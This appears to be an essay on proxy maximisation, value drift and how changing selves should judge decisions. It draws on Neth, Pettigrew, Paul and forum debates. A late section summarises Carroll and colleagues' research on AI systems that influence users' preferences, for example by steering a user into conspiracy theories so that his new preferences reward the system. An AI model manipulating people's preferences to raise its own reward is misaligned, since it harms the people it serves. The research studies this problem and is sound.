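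Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called compactness, which requires roughly that lowering one feature indefinitely must eventually either exhaust the available resources or push utility below any given level. If this holds and some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough, maximising the proxy can do unlimited damage. For example, if beauty could drop to −10, true utility would end at about −5.7. Neth objects that features often can't fall that far. The person who started with 2 units of each came out slightly ahead because beauty couldn't fall below zero. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail under those too.

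He suggests two other conditions, minimal balance and actual balance. Minimal balance holds if every best feasible state has more than the minimum of some omitted feature. If so, maximising the proxy never reaches a best state. Actual balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the user worse off than if she had done nothing.

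Minimal balance holds in the example wherever she starts, since the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. Actual balance holds if she starts with 3 of each, because the best she can do without beauty is 4.25, which is less than the 6 she starts with. It fails if she starts with 2 of each. Neither condition requires exact measurements of value, so someone who refuses to put a number on a friendship could accept both. Actual balance requires only ranking states as better or worse, and minimal balance requires only knowing which are best.

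The results describe the eventual outcome of maximisation, but not how long that takes. Neth assumes nothing about what happens along the way, so true utility might start to fall after a week or a century. A university department that counts publications may do better research for years before its researchers start publishing many versions of the same paper.

This limits what the argument shows about Ellen's choice of job. She picks one of two offers, and nobody then removes every unmeasured good from her life to raise the score. Her case would be closer to the model if she renegotiated her job every year to get a higher total. The law schools that reorganised their admissions around a ranking formula are closer still.

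### Broad and narrow utility functions

Neth thinks his results create a dilemma for anyone who wants to decide by maximising. A broad utility function covers everything a person cares about, but she can't write it down or calculate with it. A narrow one, such as income, is easy to use, but maximising it for long enough is likely to turn out badly for her. He concludes that decision procedures based on maximising good consequences, including cost-benefit analysis and the metrics of effective altruism, are often self-defeating in the long run. Bales and Railton could accept much of this, because they use the broad function as a standard and don't ask people to calculate with it.

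Neth argues that the consistency rules alone give very little guidance, because a person who maximises a terrible proxy also obeys them. This is a reply to the suggestion that people might avoid the problem if they stopped writing utility functions and just obeyed the rules, since anyone who obeys them already maximises some utility function.

She could also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how this could work if she knew how much true utility each feature yields for the resources it takes. If she has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for example, a little more happiness takes four times the resources of the same amount of beauty, so she should trade some happiness for beauty. If she always trades the features that yield least for those that yield most, and holds the others constant, she will reach the best state, assuming compactness. But she would have to measure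 every feature and its effect on true utility, and if she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy.

Neth is more hopeful about a modest method he calls chill optimisation. The user builds the best proxy she can, maximises it until things seem to be getting worse overall, then stops and looks for a better one. She only has to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because harm may come late or have an unrelated cause. An institution may also have legal reasons not to stop.

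### When the user can no longer tell

Neth's model holds true utility fixed, but a real user judges whether things are getting worse by what she cares about at the time, which may have changed. Suppose that while pursuing happiness she comes to care only a fifth as much about beauty, so that her utility becomes x + 0.2y. The move from 3 units of beauty to 2, which lowered her original utility from 6.58 to 6, now raises her utility from 4.18 to 4.40, so she keeps going. She won't notice any decline until beauty has fallen to about 1.7. By her original goals, that state is worth 5.8, less than she had at the start. If she no longer cares about beauty at all, she will never see a reason to stop.

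Neth says proxy failure explains why value capture is often bad. This explanation fits Nguyen's academic, who still wants to understand things but judges her papers by their citations. It does not fit someone who has come to want citations for their own sake, because more citations give her more of what she now wants. Anyone who calls this change a loss has to explain why her former goals should still count.

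*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) shows that this problem arises well beyond proxies. If a person's values will change during her life, expected-utility theory does not determine whether she should use her past, present or future values, or some mixture of them. For example, Pettigrew spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He disliked the thought of less time with his friends, but he had watched other people become parents and start to value time with a child more than time with friends.

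### Earlier goals, and whether to let values drift

An obvious way to judge the change is by the goals a person had when she adopted the procedure, because they were her reason for adopting it. They are also the goals that Omohundro's rational agent would protect.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but he expects that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. If his earlier goals should decide, he should sign. Another example makes this standard much less attractive. Blandine wanted to be a musician for years, but she has lost all interest and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, she gets an invitation to join a band and an offer from a university. Few people would tell her to join the band just because she used to want to be a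 musician.

Fernando's goals seem to carry more weight than Blandine's old ambition partly because he still has them when he decides. Someone adopting a scoring sheet is in Fernando's position and may reasonably want to protect what she cares about. If she has changed ten years later, those goals will be as distant from her as music is from Blandine.

One writer on an online forum goes further, arguing that people should let their values drift. In his view, people's values come from the conditions of their lives, so if those conditions change, new values will suit the new conditions better. He sees opposition to drift as attachment to the present and fear of impermanence. He also thinks much of what people call drift is just people learning something and wanting different things as a result, which he welcomes.

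A critic replies that every value has a cause. If having a cause made a value not worth protecting, no value would be, including the value of not killing people. The critic admits that evolution could have given him other values, but he doesn't see why that should make him care less about the ones he has. The essayist answers that he wasn't telling anyone what they ought to do, and that people have no position outside their own values from which to rank them. But the critic can oppose a change without such a position, because it would be bad by the values he holds, and the essayist can likewise welcome it by his.

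Another reader of such arguments worries that living in the San Francisco Bay Area has made her care less about extreme differences in wealth. She sees them so often that they anger her less. She says she didn't reason her way to this but merely got used to it. The essayist suggests that her values are probably intact, because if they had really changed she wouldn't be worried. That may be right about her, but it also means that someone whose values had changed completely would feel no unease to warn her.

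Even people who accept some drift might expect most of it to be bad by their present goals. A commenter in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, a 2019 discussion among effective altruists, gives regression to the mean as a reason. Someone who is unusually altruistic has more room to become less altruistic than to become more so, and random influences will tend to pull her towards the average. This argument is plausible, but it applies only to people with unusual values and assumes that the influences are random. It also judges the change by effective altruist values. Another forum writer complains that effective altruists talk about value drift when somebody becomes less committed to their movement, but never when somebody joins it.

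### Later goals and transformative experiences

The later self has a claim too, since she has to live with the results and knows what they are like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can judge some experiences only after having them. According to Villiger's *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate that followed Paul's 2014 book of the same name, such experiences can teach people something they could not learn otherwise and radically change their point of view. Having a child, for example, may do both.

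Someone deciding whether to have a child can't tell how good it would be for her, and she may care about different things by the time she finds out. *Rational preference in transformative experiences* summarises Paul as concluding that people either cannot use decision theory for such choices or can use only a modified form that conflicts with choosing authentically. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, raise the same difficulty for people who try to do as much good as possible and foresee that their preferences will change.

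Adopting a scoring sheet is a much smaller step than having a child. A user can try one for a month and go back. But she would not learn in a month what it is like to want a high score for its own sake after living by one for ten years, so Paul's argument may still apply to people whose work depends on a metric.

Later approval can also come too easily. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around age forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk, and she much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap it for any other, including the healthy child she could have had. She would then be glad of her decision, but that seems a poor reason to conceive now.

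In other cases, the person will later regret whatever they choose. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find a similar gap in a common legal test of whether a policy makes people better off by their own judgement. Using the test respects people's choices and draws on their knowledge of their own lives. But people who go through a life-changing experience may be happy with it and might have been equally happy without it, in which case the test is inconclusive. Paul and Sunstein think directly comparing people's welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different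 lives can be compared.

The same could happen in an office that introduces scoring sheets. If its staff like the sheets after five years, and staff at a similar office are just as content without them, satisfaction gives neither office a reason to change.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide by a weighted average of her past, present and future values. He rejects the ideas that her real utilities never change, that she could use a higher-order utility function to choose between her sets of values, and that one set of utilities is the true one.

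He explains the proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate. He thinks of himself as a group of selves, one of which is currently in charge and will later hand over to the next. His present self owes something to the future selves its decisions affect, and may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. It can give its own values a bit more weight than theirs, but it can't ignore theirs.

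Pettigrew's example of Aneri shows how much the weights matter. She can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. At present she would find police work frustrating, because it leaves so little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and after joining the police she would probably fit the work very slightly better than she now fits conservation. With invented scores, her options might look like this:

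| | Score by her present values | Score by her later values in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 7 | 7 |
| Police officer | 4 | 7.2 |

If she gives her present values half the weight, police work scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7.2 = 5.6, and she chooses conservation. If she counts one self for each of the next 40 years and weights them equally, her present self gets 2.5% of the weight. Assuming her values change within the first year, police work then scores 7.12, and she joins the police.

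Open for Debate gives no formula for deciding between these weightings, and Pettigrew accepts that a person's duties to her other selves leave her a lot of choice. Aneri also has to put the scores of her different selves on one scale, and her preferences alone don't show that a 7 from her present self means as much as a 7 from a future self who has been a police officer for ten years.

Still, the proposal makes the disagreement between a person's present and future selves explicit. Someone about to adopt a scoring system can ask how she would feel about the system after any change in her goals that she can foresee, and treat the answer as one consideration in her decision.

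### Reflective endorsement

People sometimes want their goals to change before the change happens. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with his friends would be a waste of time. Yet he would like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that spending more time with her would change him in this way. If he is still glad of the change afterwards, his earlier and later selves both approve of it, and it would be odd to call it a loss.

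One of the forum critics extends this idea to people who haven't planned to change. The critic judges a change by what the person would want if she were fully informed and had thought carefully. Changing her mind after a good moral argument tends to bring her closer to those idealised values, which brain damage would not, so she has no reason to resist it. By this standard, the woman in the Bay Area would be right to worry, because familiarity rather than argument made her less angry.

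The essayist replies that idealised values are a product of people's reasoning and may not correspond to anything real, so he is nervous about using them to justify a policy. His worry is strongest when careful people could reach different conclusions, as they could about Carlsmith's three worlds. If no fact determines which order a person would settle on, we can't tell whether she has moved away from it.

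A more practical test is to give the earlier and later selves the same facts, and have the later self recall in detail what she used to care about. If the earlier Ellen would still object to her new love of money and the later Ellen is content with it, the test doesn't show which of them is right. By Paul's argument, the earlier Ellen might also be unable to understand some of the facts without having had the experience herself.

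### When preferences can be influenced

These difficulties get worse when a system's designers also affect the preferences people use to judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for AI systems that try to do what people want. They compare eight standards for judging such a system and find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it often lets the system do almost nothing.

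In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He never wants to see them at first, but if he does see them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and always wants to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later exposure scores 100. If the system adds up these scores, influencing Bob comes out ahead from the third step. If it uses only his final preferences, influencing him is best even with one step.

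Using his initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, because the system would draw him back in if he later lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Using initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that the system leaves a person unchanged. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because that is what he originally wanted.

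Another standard judges the change by the preferences people would have developed without the system. This resembles comparing people who use scoring sheets with similar people who don't. It avoids lock-in without letting the system influence people freely, but it rules out helping them develop better preferences than they would have reached by themselves.

Carroll and colleagues also propose acting only when the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule is safe, but in Bob's case it permits only doing nothing.

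They note that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence looks welcome. The system might, for instance, play Bob opera, which he dislikes at first and then comes to love. Most people would judge this case differently, though his preferences change in the same pattern. So the pattern alone does not always show whether a change was a loss. People also have to judge what the new preferences are for and how the person came to have them.

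The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove only that each standard can fail, not that it often does. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. The problem also arises without AI. An employer who introduces performance scores and surveys the staff a year later is judging the scores by the staff's final preferences. The survey will favour the scores if the staff have learned to love them, but also if those who hated them have left.

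### Safeguards

Each standard supports different precautions for someone who is about to adopt a formal procedure:

| Standard | Precaution | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier goals | Write down the aims before starting, and have an outsider check results against them | Preserves early mistakes |
| Later goals | Run a trial, and ask people who have used the procedure for years | Favours whatever people get used to |
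| Weighted selves | Include the procedure's likely effect on its user in the decision to adopt it | Nobody can fix the weights precisely |
| Reflective endorsement | Take regular breaks, and give a reason for every change of aims | People find reasons easily |
| Agreement of all possible selves | Use the procedure only where earlier and later goals both favour it | May rule it out entirely |

A written statement of aims is also likely to be incomplete, so someone who checks her results against it may just be maximising another narrow utility function. She could reduce this risk by also recording particular decisions she was proud of or regretted. Ellen might write down that she once left work early to see her daughter in a play and has never regretted it. If she reads this ten years later and can't see why she went, that suggests her goals have changed in a way that comparing totals would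 not have shown.

Without such a record, a user's reasons for a change in her goals are weak evidence that she chose it. In the Swedish election experiment, most people defended answers they had never given. A user who explains why she now puts less weight on family time may likewise be defending a change she never chose.

A trial is most useful when users are free to stop at the end of it. A binding agreement like Fernando's removes that freedom, and makes sense only for someone who trusts his present goals more than his later ones. An organisation can combine the two approaches by making the procedure easy to abandon but requiring a long delay before anyone changes the organisation's stated aims.

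Neth's advice to stop when things get worse works only if someone, not necessarily the user, can still tell that they are getting worse. The foundation that ranks job-training schemes by cost per placement could ask two former committee members to read a sample of each year's grants without seeing the scores. They would remember why the foundation used to ask how the schemes treated their clients, even if no current member did.
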